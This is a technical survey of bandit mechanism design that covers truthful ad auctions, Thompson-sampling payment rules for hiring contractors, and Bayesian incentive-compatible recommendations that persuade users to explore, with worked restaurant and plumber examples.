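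The paper's standard of honesty is strict. No advertiser may gain by misstating its value, whatever the others bid and whichever ads users would have clicked on. Standard auction theory then leaves almost no freedom over prices. If an advertiser who bids $x$ would get $C(x)$ clicks, then $C(x)$ must never fall as $x$ rises, and an advertiser who bids $b$ must pay

$$b\,C(b) - \int_0^b C(x)\,dx.$$

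In simple cases, each click costs the lowest bid that would have won it. Calculating that payment requires knowing what would have happened at every lower bid.

Suppose the site has two rounds and two advertisers, one established and one new. It shows the higher bidder's ad first. If that is the established ad, the site shows it again in the second round. If it is the new ad, the site shows it again only if the user clicks, and otherwise switches to the established ad. The established advertiser bids 10, the newcomer bids 6, and users click on the established ad in both rounds.

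The first click should cost the established advertiser 6, because a bid below 6 would have lost that round. The price of the second click depends on whether the user would have clicked on the new ad in the first round. If so, the established advertiser needed to bid more than 6 to get the second round, so the second click should also cost 6. If not, any bid would have won the second round, so the second click should be free. The correct total is therefore either 12 or 6, and the site can't determine which because it never showed the new ad.

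No fixed charge solves this problem. If the site always charges 6, an established advertiser with a true value of 4 can gain by bidding 10 when the user would have clicked on the new ad. It pays 6 for two clicks worth 8 in total, while an honest bid would get it nothing. If the site always charges 12, an advertiser with a value of 8 can gain by bidding below 6 when the user would have ignored the new ad. It gets one free click worth 8, while an honest bid would gain it only 4. Any charge between 6 and 12 makes both kinds of lie profitable for some values.

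### Separated rules

Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins call a round influential if, for some bids, a different outcome in that round would change which ad appears later. A rule is exploration-separated if bids have no effect on the choice of ad in any influential round. The rule in the example is not exploration-separated, because the bids determine which ad appears in the first round, and a click on the new ad in that round affects the choice in the second.

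For two advertisers, they prove that a deterministic rule can be made truthful if and only if it is exploration-separated and an advertiser never loses a round by raising its bid. The theorem assumes that multiplying all bids by the same number doesn't change the rule's choices, and that the price per click always lies between zero and the bid. It also excludes rules that behave differently only at isolated bids.

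With more advertisers, the corresponding condition is weak separation. Bids may affect who gets an influential round, but an advertiser whose later rounds depend on that round's outcome can't change who gets it by raising its own bid. Weak separation implies full separation if rescaling all the bids doesn't change the allocation and no advertiser's bid can move a round between two others.

The proof generalises the example. It compares two patterns of clicks that differ only in a click the site didn't see. Because raising a bid never loses the advertiser a round, the unseen click affects the advertiser's later rounds in the same direction at every lower bid. The effects can't cancel out in the integral, so the two patterns require different payments. But the site has the same data in both cases, so it can only charge the same amount.

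### The cost of separation

The simplest mechanism that satisfies the theorem first shows every ad equally often, free for a fixed number of rounds. It then multiplies each ad's clicks by its bid and gives all the remaining rounds to the ad with the highest score. With two advertisers and 10,000 rounds, the formula in the paper gives each ad about 613 free rounds. Suppose ad A gets 60 clicks with a bid of 10, and ad B gets 80 clicks with a bid of 6. Their scores are 600 and 480, so A gets the other 8,774 rounds and its owner pays 480/60 = 8 for each click. A's bid affects whether it wins but not the price, so its owner has no reason to lie. The site sees hundreds more clicks in the second phase, but must not use them to change its choice.

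The regret of this mechanism is of order $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. A first phase of $N$ rounds can add regret proportional to $N$, because the site has to keep showing an ad even when its low bid makes it a poor choice. The estimated click rates then have errors of order $1/\sqrt N$, which can add regret of about $T/\sqrt N$ in the second phase. The total is smallest when $N$ is of order $T^{2/3}$.

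Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins prove that, with $k$ advertisers, every exploration-separated rule has worst-case regret of at least order $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. A rule with many rounds that ignore the bids does badly when one advertiser's clicks are worth twice as much as the others', while a rule with few such rounds can't reliably detect that one ad has a slightly higher click rate. Ordinary bandit algorithms achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, their regret over a million rounds would be 1,000, compared with 10,000 for an exploration-separated rule. The difference is even larger when one ad is clearly the best, because an ordinary algorithm's regret then grows only logarithmically.

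For two advertisers, this bound applies to all deterministic truthful mechanisms that meet the theorem's conditions. For three or more, it also requires the assumption about moving rounds between rivals, and the paper leaves open whether a weakly separated rule could do better without that assumption.

Nikhil Devanur and Sham Kakade independently found a parallel $T^{2/3}$ result in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*. They measure the search engine's lost revenue, while Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins measure lost welfare, as Das Sarma, Gujar and Narahari (2018) point out in *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions*. Devanur and Kakade's benchmark is the revenue from a standard truthful auction in which the search engine already knows the click rates. Their bound for two advertisers also covers deterministic mechanisms that are truthful only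 with high probability, and they match it with almost the same two-phase design.

Das Sarma and colleagues extend the problem to pages with several ad spaces. They find that truthful mechanisms can have regret proportional to $T$ if an ad's click rate in one space is unrelated to its rate in another.

### Why Thompson sampling is not separated

Thompson sampling can account for bids by multiplying each ad's posterior draw by its bid and showing the ad with the highest product. Suppose the first draws are 0.5 for the established ad and 0.7 for the new one. With bids of 10 and 6, the products are 5 and 4.2, so the site shows the established ad. If the established advertiser had bid 8, its product would have been 4 and the site would have shown the new ad. The new ad's posterior would then have changed from Beta(1,1) to Beta(2,1) after a click or Beta(1,2) without one, which would have affected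 its later draws. The rule isn't exploration-separated, because bids affect which ad is shown in a round that influences later rounds.

The theorem concerns deterministic rules, but it also limits Thompson sampling, which becomes deterministic once all its random numbers are fixed in advance. With two advertisers, no payments that meet the theorem's conditions can make honesty optimal for every pattern of clicks and every sequence of random numbers. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins show that the $T^{2/3}$ bound still applies when the rule is chosen at random from exploration-separated ones.

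A principal that wants lower regret therefore needs a weaker standard of honesty. It can require honesty to be optimal only on average over the random numbers, or only within the current round.

### Random refunds instead of calculated prices

*Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) describes a mechanism that makes honest bidding worthwhile on average over the mechanism's random numbers. It occasionally lowers an advertiser's bid and observes what happens, instead of calculating what would have happened at lower bids. With a small probability $q$, it multiplies a bid by $\gamma^{1/(1-q)}$, where $\gamma$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and otherwise it leaves the bid alone. It then runs the bandit algorithm once with the resulting bids.

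An advertiser whose bid was unchanged pays its original bid for every click. An advertiser whose bid was lowered also pays its original bid for every click but gets a refund of $1/q$ times that amount, so it receives a net $1/q - 1$ times its original bid per click.

Suppose one click is for sale, the rival bids 6, and an advertiser bids 10. For simplicity, suppose also that the mechanism changes only this advertiser's bid and that $q = 0.01$. With probability 0.99, the bid stays at 10, and the advertiser wins and pays 10. With probability 0.01, the mechanism lowers the bid. The lowered bid still wins about 40% of the time, and when it does, the advertiser receives 990. The expected payment is about 9.90 − 3.93 = 5.97, close to the 6 that an ordinary second-price auction would charge.

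On average, the random refund thus equals the integral in the payment formula. The exponent in $\gamma^{1/(1-q)}$ makes this equality exact by correcting for the effect of occasionally lowering bids on an advertiser's expected clicks.

The refunds can be very large. The regret theorem sets $q = 1/T$ so that the lowered bids rarely affect the choices. With 10,000 rounds, an advertiser who bids 10 and gets 50 clicks normally pays 500. If the mechanism lowers the bid and the advertiser still gets 50 clicks, the advertiser receives almost 5 million. An honest advertiser never pays more than its clicks are worth to it, but the site risks paying a refund of this size. A larger $q$ reduces the refunds but changes the choices more often. Wilkens and Sivan later proved that no general conversion of this kind has a better worst-case trade-off.

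### Which algorithms qualify

The conversion requires the bandit algorithm to be monotone, meaning that a higher bid never reduces an advertiser's expected number of clicks. If the algorithm is monotone for every fixed pattern of clicks, averaging only over its own random numbers, then honest bidding is optimal for every pattern. If it is monotone only when the clicks are averaged over too, honest bidding is optimal only on that average.

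Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins prove the weaker kind of monotonicity for UCB1 and similar deterministic algorithms. With $n$ advertisers, the resulting mechanism has regret of order $\sqrt{nT\log T}$, which beats the $T^{2/3}$ bound.

UCB1 isn't monotone for every fixed pattern of clicks. Suppose there are two rounds, and users would ignore both ads in the first and click on either in the second. An advertiser may do better by lowering its bid, so that its rival's ad is shown and ignored in the first round and its own ad is shown in the second.

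To get the stronger guarantee, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins designed an algorithm called NewCB. It assigns rounds to the ads in rotation and learns about each ad only from that ad's own rounds. Once an ad is clearly inferior, NewCB drops it and gives its rounds to a remaining ad, but doesn't learn from the results of those reassigned rounds. Its regret has the same order as UCB1's. Since NewCB is deterministic and monotone, the earlier impossibility result must come from the missing information about clicks, not from a lack of monotone algorithms.

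Their proof for UCB1 doesn't cover Thompson sampling, whose choices are random. With two advertisers, however, it is easy to adapt by comparing two runs, as in Feng and colleagues' coupling proof. Each ad's successive showings have the same results in both runs, but advertiser 1 bids high in one and low in the other. Whenever ad 1 has been shown equally often in both runs, so has ad 2, and the posteriors are identical. The higher bid then gives ad 1 at least as good a chance of being shown next. If both runs use the same random number to decide whether ad 1 is shown, it is never shown more often in the low-bid run than in the high-bid run. Thompson sampling is therefore monotone on average over clicks and draws, and the random refunds make honesty optimal over the whole horizon on the same average.

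With three advertisers, this argument fails. Ad 1 may have been shown equally often in both runs while ads 2 and 3 split the remaining rounds differently. The posteriors for ads 2 and 3 then differ between the runs, and ad 1 may face stronger competition in the high-bid run. Feng and colleagues' proof fails for Thompson sampling at a similar step. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins don't prove monotonicity for this case, so their paper doesn't establish truthfulness over the whole horizon for Thompson sampling in general.

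### Paying from the posterior draws

Ghalme, Jain and colleagues (2017), in *Thompson Sampling Based Mechanisms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, require honesty to be optimal only within the current round. Their model fits a landlord who hires a plumber for each repair. A satisfactory repair is worth $M$ to the landlord, and an unsatisfactory one is worth nothing. Each plumber has a fixed private cost and an unknown probability of doing a satisfactory job. Plumbers may submit a new bid for every repair.

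The landlord samples a quality $\theta_i$ from each plumber's Beta posterior and hires the plumber with the highest $M\theta_i - b_i$, where $b_i$ is the plumber's bid. If everyone bids honestly, expected welfare regret is of order $\ln T$, as in ordinary Thompson sampling.

The paper's main mechanism, TSM-R, uses the same draws to set the payment. If plumber $i$ wins and plumber $j$ comes second, the winner receives

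$$M\theta_i - M\theta_j + b_j.$$

Suppose $M$ is £50, the draws are 0.8 and 0.7, and the two plumbers bid their true costs of £10 and £8. Their scores are 40 − 10 = 30 and 35 − 8 = 27. Plumber 1 wins and is paid 40 − 35 + 8 = £13, which is £3 more than the job costs.

The payment of £13 is also the highest bid with which plumber 1 could have won. Any bid below £13 wins and brings the same payment, while a bid above £13 loses the job and the £3 gain. If plumber 1's cost were £15, an honest bid would lose the job, and a bid low enough to win would bring £13, a loss of £2. The same reasoning applies to any draws and any rival bids, because the payment doesn't depend on the winner's own bid and an honest plumber wins exactly when the payment covers the cost.

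Ghalme and colleagues call this within-period truthfulness. It holds for every individual draw, so it doesn't require the landlord's prior to be correct or the plumbers to believe it. Even if false reviews had distorted the posterior, a plumber who cared only about today's job would still do best by bidding their true cost.

The landlord pays more when the draws are more uncertain. Suppose two plumbers each have a cost of £10 and a uniform prior. The winner receives £10 plus £50 times the difference between the draws, which averages one-third, so the expected payment is about £26.67. If both have satisfied the landlord in 450 of 500 jobs, the average difference is much smaller and the expected payment is less than £11. These extra payments are transfers, so they don't count as regret.

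### An allowance that rewards underbidding

A second mechanism, TSM-D, chooses the winner in the same way but pays according to the estimated qualities, so payments don't vary with the draws. Without a correction, an honest winner could lose money. Suppose plumber 1's draw is 0.8 and plumber 2's is 0.7, but their success rates so far are 0.72 and 0.75. Plumber 1 wins with a bid of £10 but would receive only £36 − £37.50 + £8 = £6.50.

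TSM-D therefore adds an allowance for uncertainty:

$$2M\left(\sqrt{\frac{4\gamma\ln t}{N_i}} + \sqrt{\frac{4\gamma\ln t}{N_j}}\right),$$

where $t$ is the round, $N_i$ and $N_j$ are the numbers of jobs the two plumbers have done, and $\gamma$ is a constant of at least 1. With the smallest allowed constant, $\gamma = 1$, an honest winner loses money in round 1,000 with a probability of at most about two in a million.

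This protection is expensive. In round 1,000, when each plumber has done 500 jobs, the allowance is about £47, nearly the full value of a satisfactory repair. Plumber 1 would receive £53.50.

The allowance doesn't necessarily shrink to zero over time either. The number of jobs Thompson sampling gives an inferior plumber grows only like $\ln t$, so $\ln t/N_j$ can settle at a positive value. For a rival who satisfies the landlord 87% of the time and is £5 per job worse than the best plumber, their part of the allowance would settle at about £62.

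Ghalme and colleagues state that TSM-D makes honesty optimal with probability approaching 1, but their proof has an error. They assume that a plumber who wins by bidding below cost almost certainly won't profit, even though this plumber also collects the allowance. In the example, plumber 2's cost is £8, and an honest bid loses. A bid of £4 raises the score to 31 and wins the job. Plumber 2 then receives 37.5 − 36 + 10 + 47 = £58.50 and gains £50.50. TSM-D gives plumbers a strong reason to bid below cost, so the claimed guarantee doesn't hold.

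### How much the payments vary

Ghalme and colleagues wanted to avoid the wide swings in payments that the random refunds cause. Assuming honest bids, they show that the variance of each provider's gain under TSM-D, averaged over the rounds, tends to zero. Payments could still be high, since the best provider could receive the same large allowance every time.

Under TSM-R, the best provider's long-run variance is at most $M^2/6$ when the providers' possible rewards overlap. With $M = 50$, the standard deviation is at most about 20. Every other provider's variance, averaged over the rounds, tends to zero because those providers rarely win.

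If one provider's cost advantage is so large that even its failures are better for welfare than a rival's successes, the principal never hires the rival and so never learns the rival's quality. The best provider's payment therefore keeps changing with the rival's draws. With a uniform prior and $M = 50$, those draws alone give the payment a standard deviation of about 14. The paper's bound for this case is $\Delta^2/(6\mu_{\min}^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the largest gap in expected reward and $\mu_{\min}$ is the lowest possible quality.

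The simulations used two providers with qualities of 0.87 and 0.9, $M = 50$ and 1,000 repetitions. The researchers fixed the outcome of every possible job in advance, so the results varied only because of the mechanisms' randomness. The best provider's gains varied least under TSM-D and slightly more under TSM-R. Under both, they varied much less than under the UCB-based mechanism of Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, for gaps from 0.5 to 50 after 5,000 rounds.

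The mechanisms in that comparison have different guarantees, since the random refunds protect honesty over the whole horizon and TSM-R protects it only within a round. The simulations also assume honest bids, which TSM-D doesn't encourage.

### Losing today to earn more tomorrow

TSM-R's guarantee is sufficient only if providers ignore later rounds. Ghalme and colleagues justify this by assuming that providers are risk averse and know neither the number of rounds nor the probabilities of future events. But a plumber who doesn't know how many repairs the landlord will need may still expect more than one. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that a provider with beliefs about the future might overbid to lose the current round.

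Suppose an established plumber has a cost of £10 and a record long enough to show that 80% of their jobs are satisfactory. A newcomer bids £8 and has no record, so the landlord's prior for the newcomer is uniform. The established plumber expects to gain £14.44 on the next repair from an honest bid.

The established plumber could bid £50 and let the newcomer do the job. If the newcomer succeeds, the established plumber's expected gain on the following repair falls to £7.32, and if the newcomer fails, it rises to £21.56. A plumber who shares the landlord's beliefs considers both results equally likely, so the expected gain on that repair is still £14.44. Losing on purpose therefore gives up today's gain for no expected benefit.

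The same is true of all later repairs. Before any job, the expected posterior after it equals the current posterior, so the next draw has the same distribution on average, whoever gets the job. So if a plumber shares the landlord's prior and expects rivals' bids to stay the same, honest bidding is optimal over the whole series of repairs.

The result changes if the established plumber knows that the newcomer always does unsatisfactory work. Losing the first repair would then certainly expose the newcomer's poor work. Over ten repairs, honest bidding would give the established plumber an expected total gain of about £192. Losing the first repair on purpose and bidding honestly afterwards would raise that to about £201, provided the newcomer keeps bidding £8. The landlord would get a failed repair and then pay more for later ones.

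Private knowledge can also encourage low bids. A newcomer who knows that the landlord underestimates the quality of their work may bid below cost to get hired and build a record. TSM-R makes both strategies unprofitable in the current round, but it doesn't remove the benefit in later rounds. Honesty over several rounds can therefore depend on whether the providers believe the prior, even though honesty within a single round doesn't depend on the prior.

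## Users who can refuse a recommendation

Restaurants and plumbers want repeat business, so their current behaviour depends on what a bandit algorithm will do later. A diner who uses a platform only once has no stake in its later decisions and can ignore its advice. The platform could pay such diners to explore, but in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) asked what it can achieve just by controlling what diners know.

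### The model

Users arrive one at a time. Each makes one choice, collects the reward and leaves. The platform observes every choice and reward, but a user sees only the platform's message. The users and the platform share a prior, and each user knows their own place in line. The platform announces its rule for choosing messages in advance and keeps to it. It aims to maximise the users' total reward, while each user cares only about their own.

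Kremer and colleagues give the navigation service Waze as an example. To know how traffic is moving, Waze needs drivers on every road, and its president has admitted that it sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route. If Waze did this too often, drivers would stop using it.

A platform that sends only recommendations is Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC) if the following holds in every round, for every arm $i$ that it might recommend and every other arm $j$:

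$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_i - \mu_j \mid \text{the platform recommends arm } i] \ge 0.$$

The user calculates this expectation from the prior and the announced rule, assuming that earlier users followed their recommendations. The recommendation is also evidence. A diner who is told "B" considers when the platform would have recommended B and updates their beliefs about both restaurants.

### Why a recommendation is enough

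The platform could also send reviews, averages or the whole history, but *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) proves that such messages give it no extra influence over users who reason in this way. In any policy with richer messages, the platform can replace each message with the name of the arm the user would have chosen after reading it. A diner who hears only "B" knows they would have chosen B after any of the messages it might stand for. B was at least as good as A in each of those cases, so it is also at least as good on average, and every user makes the same choice as before. To make the replacement, the platform has to know the prior well enough to predict users' choices.

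Telling users more can even do harm. In the two-restaurant example, everyone knew that A satisfies 60% of diners. Suppose instead that A satisfies either 90% or 30%, with equal probability, so its mean is still 60%. B is new, and its satisfaction rate has a uniform prior with a mean of 50%. A has had enough diners for the platform to learn which rate is true. If the platform publishes this, everyone tries B when A is bad, but nobody ever tries B when A is good, even though B has a 10% chance of being better.

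Slivkins gives a general result that he credits to Mark Sellke. With two arms and full disclosure, the probability that users never try B, the arm with the lower prior mean, is at least the gap between the prior means. A's expected lead over B given the data starts at that gap, and its average over all possible histories stays there. In histories where users eventually try B, the lead is zero or below when they first do. The histories where they never try B must therefore contribute at least the full gap to the average. Since the lead cannot exceed 1, the total probability of those histories is at least the gap.

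Full disclosure can still perform well when users differ enough to try different arms on their own. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) cites work in which this happens, though it requires strong assumptions about the users and the rewards.

### Concealing exploration among good advice

In *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015) hide occasional exploration among recommendations that exploit. In the example, the platform knows whether A is good and the next diner doesn't. With a small probability $e$, the platform explores by recommending B regardless of what it knows. Otherwise it exploits, recommending A if A is good and B if A is bad. A diner who is recommended B can't tell whether the platform is exploring.

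To decide whether to comply, the diner weighs two possibilities:

- **The platform is exploiting.** It then recommends B only if A is bad, which has probability 0.5, and B is better by 0.2 in that case. The expected gain from following the advice is $(1-e) \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = (1-e) \times 0.1$.
- **The platform is exploring.** The recommendation then says nothing about A, whose mean is still 0.1 above B's. The expected loss is $e \times 0.1$.

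The diner follows the advice if the gain covers the loss, so $e$ can be at most one half. At that limit, the platform recommends B 75% of the time, and A is bad in two-thirds of those cases. Hearing "B" therefore lowers the diner's estimate of A from 0.6 to 0.5, the same as B's. A diner who hears "A" knows that A is good, and so has no reason to refuse that recommendation either.

No other messaging scheme would send more diners to B. For problems of this form, Slivkins shows that the highest achievable probability of a diner going to B is (A's better value − A's mean) / (A's better value − B's mean). Here it is (0.9 − 0.6)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75, compared with 0.5 under full disclosure.

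The proof only needs to compare the loss from exploring with the gain from exploiting, because a separate coin flip decides which the platform does. The flip is independent of the restaurants' quality, so the expected loss from exploring is exactly the prior gap, and the gain from exploiting can be calculated separately. Thompson sampling has no separate coin flip, and its chance of recommending B changes with everything it learns about either restaurant, so proving that diners will comply requires a different argument.

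### The best schedule when one visit reveals everything

Kremer and colleagues found the optimal policy for two arms with independent priors and fixed rewards. The first user takes the arm with the higher prior mean. If its reward is low, the platform asks the second user to try the other arm. If the reward is somewhat higher, the platform asks the third user instead, and so on through a rising series of thresholds. Once users have tried both arms, the platform knows both rewards, and every later user gets the better arm.

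The thresholds rise because each successful experiment makes later recommendations more attractive. Suppose arm 1's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and arm 2's follows a Beta(1,2) distribution, whose mean is one-third. If the second user knew arm 1's reward, they would try arm 2 only if that reward was below one-third. If they see only the recommendation, the platform can send them to arm 2 whenever arm 1's reward is below two-thirds, because rewards below that level average one-third.

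The third user has another reason to comply, since the platform may be recommending arm 2 because the second user found it better. The platform can therefore have the third user explore when arm 1's reward is as high as about 0.86. For the fourth user, the limit is above 0.99. Incentives delay exploration by only a few users in this example, though the platform would still skip exploration if arm 1's reward was so high that too few later users could benefit. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of users who take the worse arm stays bounded, however many users there are.

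The platform can do better when users know less about their place in line. If drivers know only whether they are travelling before, during or after rush hour, it does better than if they know their exact place, and if they know nothing about their position, it can do as well as if it could give orders. However, drivers would then have a reason to try to find out their position. A platform that wants to avoid this can use the policy for users who know their exact place. Kremer and colleagues argue that a platform with money for payments should spend all of it on the second user, who is the hardest to persuade.

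### Noisy rewards and longer runs

One visit to a real restaurant reveals much less. Mansour and colleagues therefore divide the users into groups of $L$. The first group goes to A, and the platform uses the results to decide which restaurant looks better. In each later group, it picks one diner at random to try B and sends the others to the restaurant that looked better after the first group. Each diner's chance of being the one who explores is $1/L$. Diners comply if

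$$L \ge 1 + \frac{\text{prior gap}}{G},$$

where $G$ is the probability that the data favour B, multiplied by B's expected lead when they do. If the platform knows A's quality exactly, $G$ is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so $L$ must be at least 2. This is the same limit as $e \le 1/2$.

With a single diner's verdict on A, B looks better only if that diner was dissatisfied. Dissatisfaction has probability 0.4 and lowers the estimate of A to 0.375, so $G$ = 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. The groups then need at least three diners. Extra data never reduce $G$, so the platform doesn't have to enlarge the groups as it learns.

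The concealed rounds can also run an entire bandit algorithm. Once the platform has enough samples of every arm, one randomly chosen user in each group receives the algorithm's choice, and only that user's reward goes back to the algorithm. The others get the arm with the highest estimated mean. The algorithm could be Thompson sampling, which would then learn from one user in $L$. If its Bayesian regret after $n$ rounds is $R(n)$, the whole scheme has Bayesian regret of at most

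$$L \cdot R(T/L)$$

after $T$ rounds, plus the cost of the initial samples. When $R(n)$ is of order $\sqrt n$, concealment multiplies this bound by $\sqrt L$, so groups of four double it.

Separating exploration from exploitation raises regret less here than in the advertising auctions, where regret rose to order $T^{2/3}$, because the exploring branch can use everything learned so far to choose its next experiment. Kremer and colleagues' extension to noisy rewards used a fixed schedule of experiments and had regret of order $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Mansour and colleagues reduced this to order $\sqrt T$ by letting the experiments depend on earlier results.

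### Arms that information cannot reach

None of this works in the original version of the example, where everyone knows that A satisfies exactly 60% of diners. The platform can't learn anything about A that would make B, with its mean of 0.5, look better. A diner who is told to try B knows that the platform is experimenting and goes to A. Thompson sampling would recommend B to 40% of diners and none of them would go, although paying them 0.1 would persuade them.

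The condition that fails here is pairwise non-dominance. An arm $i$ satisfies it if

$$\Pr\big[\mu_j < \mathbb{E}[\mu_i]\big] > 0 \quad \text{for every other arm } j.$$

Sellke and Slivkins prove that for independent priors, except some degenerate ones, a BIC algorithm can explore arm $i$ if and only if every other arm has some chance of being worse than arm $i$ is expected to be.

The condition is necessary because nobody has tried arm $i$ when it is first recommended, so the user's estimate of it is still its prior mean. If a rival's true mean can't be below that prior mean, no data could make the user prefer arm $i$. Constructing an algorithm that reaches every arm that meets the condition is harder than showing that the condition is necessary. The platform can leave out the arms that fail it, since no user would want to switch to them.

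When the arms' qualities are related, the condition isn't enough. Mansour and colleagues describe priors under which the first arm's mean is independent of its lead over the second. Suppose restaurant B is 0.2 better than restaurant A with probability 0.4 and 0.3 worse with probability 0.6, however good or bad A is. A may turn out to be far worse than diners initially expected B to be, but bad news about A is equally bad news about B, which remains 0.1 worse in expectation. The relevant condition for two arms is that some possible set of results from the first could make the second look better.

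### The regret guarantee and its weak point

The scheme with groups needs exact knowledge of the prior, and its guarantee is an average over that prior. Mansour and colleagues also designed an algorithm that avoids both limitations when the arms' qualities are independent. After collecting initial samples, it recommends the remaining arms in turn and drops any arm that is clearly worse than another. A user who hears "B" at this stage knows that B is either the clear winner or too close to its rivals for the data to separate them. The possible loss in the second case is small enough for the gain in the first to cover it. With $K$ arms and a gap of $\Delta$ between the best two, ordinary expected regret is at most

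$$c_P + c_0 \min\left\{\frac{K\log T}{\Delta},\ \sqrt{K T\log T}\right\},$$

where $c_0$ is a fixed constant and $c_P$ depends on the prior.

The part that grows with $T$ is essentially what the platform could achieve if users had to obey. The weakness is $c_P$, which has no upper limit even for two arms. For instance, if diners gave A only a 1% chance of being the bad kind, A's mean would be 0.894 and $G$ would be 0.002. In the scheme with groups, the platform could then explore with only one diner in 198.

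Adding more arms can make exploration much rarer. Suppose B's rivals are ten restaurants like A, each independently good or bad with equal odds, and the platform has learned which are which. B looks best only if all ten are bad, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The platform can then send only one diner in 513 to B as an experiment. With twenty rivals, it can send fewer than one in 500,000.

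Mansour and colleagues conjectured that incentive-compatibility makes this exponential growth unavoidable. Sellke and Slivkins later showed that a better algorithm avoids it for many priors, though not for all.

### Trust, shared beliefs and concealment

All of these guarantees depend on what users believe, and real users don't share a prior. Mansour and colleagues' elimination algorithm partly addresses this problem by allowing users to have different priors, which they needn't know exactly. Users must agree on how the arms rank at the outset, and each must know that their own prior satisfies the algorithm's conditions. The platform doesn't need a full prior, only the ranking, a rough figure for the lowest prior mean and an upper bound on one other number. The guarantee still doesn't cover diners who disagree about which restaurant looks better at the start.

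Users also have to trust the platform to explore no more often than it announced. In the example, a platform that promised $e$ = 0.5 but secretly used 0.6 would get more information about B. Diners who followed its advice would expect 0.58 instead of the 0.6 they could get by always going to A, and no diner could detect this from a single recommendation. Mansour and colleagues assume that the platform can commit to the rate it announces, and suggest that users who doubt this could check the mechanism themselves or rely on a third party.

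Another reply, from Immorlica and colleagues, is to show each user a selected part of the past data instead of a bare recommendation. Users then only need to respond sensibly to that data, without analysing an opaque policy. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (2023) objects that the users' behaviour isn't fully Bayesian, because they average the data they see without considering how the platform selected it. Immorlica and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because their selection method doesn't bias the data.

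The ethical objection is that the platform withholds information that would help the user. Mansour and colleagues answer that the arrangement is fair, since nobody expects to do worse than by ignoring the platform and choosing on the prior alone. This guarantee can be weak. In the example, at $e$ = 0.5, a diner who follows the advice expects 0.6, the same as they would get at A without the platform. With full information they would expect 0.7, but the platform uses the entire value of its knowledge about A to learn about B.

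The BIC condition also does not restrict the purpose of the experiments. Mansour and colleagues point out that a planner could use the concealed rounds to study the worst options in detail, so that legislators could ban them.

Mansour and colleagues see a stronger case for concealment in medical trials, where patients' reluctance to take part is a major obstacle. Trials already keep interim results from patients and doctors, because people who knew which treatment was ahead might become biased towards it. Mansour and colleagues understand informed consent to require disclosing some facts about a trial, but not the outcomes so far. Payments can also distort who takes part, for example by attracting poorer patients, whereas a BIC recommendation gives every patient who shares the prior the same reason to accept. They still call their proposal highly idealised, because real patients differ in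 their beliefs and attitudes to risk.

Slivkins lists several other ways users may depart from the model. They may dislike being singled out for an experiment or refuse advice that comes without evidence. They may also match probabilities themselves, so that they sometimes choose the option they think is worse.

Concealment also fails if the information leaks. A diner who hears from a friend that A is excellent will refuse a recommendation to try B, whatever the value of $e$. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) notes that the early designs assumed the principal knew everything its users knew. Later models allow for limited leaks, such as users who can see the choice and reward of the person right before them.

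## Proving that users will follow Thompson sampling

Mansour and colleagues could weigh exploring against exploiting because a separate coin flip decided between them. Thompson sampling has no such flip, so Sellke and Slivkins use a different argument to prove that self-interested users will follow it once the platform has enough initial data about every arm. As before, users share the platform's prior, know their place in line and see only a recommendation. The proof also assumes that the arms' qualities are independent, so visiting one restaurant reveals nothing about another.

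### What a recommendation is worth

A user who hears "arm $i$" complies if, given that recommendation, arm $i$'s expected lead over every other arm $j$ is at least zero. Multiplying the lead by the probability of the recommendation doesn't change its sign, so the proof works with the product. Write $\mathbb{E}_t$ and $\Pr_t$ for expectations and probabilities given the platform's data before round $t$. The draws in round $t$ contain no information about the true means beyond what is already in the data. Given the data, the lead and the recommendation are therefore independent, and the condition becomes

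$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_t[\mu_i-\mu_j]\times \Pr\nolimits_t(\text{the platform recommends } i)\,\big]\ge 0.$$

So far, this would hold for any bandit algorithm. With Thompson sampling, the matching identity replaces the chance of recommending arm $i$ with the chance that arm $i$ is best:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_t[\mu_i-\mu_j]\times \Pr\nolimits_t(\text{arm } i \text{ is best})\,\big]\ge 0.$$

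Both factors are now beliefs about the true means, and Bayes' rule determines how they respond to data. Because the matched probabilities form a martingale, the average of the second factor also never changes. In the restaurant example, a diner in any round therefore has a 0.4 chance of being recommended B. Data changes only how closely that recommendation follows B's estimated lead.

### The two restaurants again

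In the original example, everyone knows that A satisfies 60% of diners, and B's success rate has a uniform prior. The table shows the two factors for every record B could have after up to two visits.

| B's record | Probability of this record | B's estimated mean minus 0.6 | Chance that B is best | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visits | 1 | −0.100 | 0.400 | −0.0400 |
| One satisfied | 1/2 | +0.067 | 0.640 | +0.0427 |
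| One dissatisfied | 1/2 | −0.267 | 0.160 | −0.0427 |
| Two satisfied | 1/3 | +0.150 | 0.784 | +0.1176 |
| One of each | 1/3 | −0.100 | 0.352 | −0.0352 |
| Two dissatisfied | 1/3 | −0.350 | 0.064 | −0.0224 |

To find what a diner who hears "B" expects relative to A, average the products for a given number of visits and divide by 0.4:

- With no visits, the result is −0.04/0.4 = −0.1.
- With one visit, the two products cancel exactly, so the result is 0.
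- With two visits, the average is (0.1176 − 0.0352 − 0.0224)/3 = 0.02, and the result is 0.02/0.4 = +0.05.

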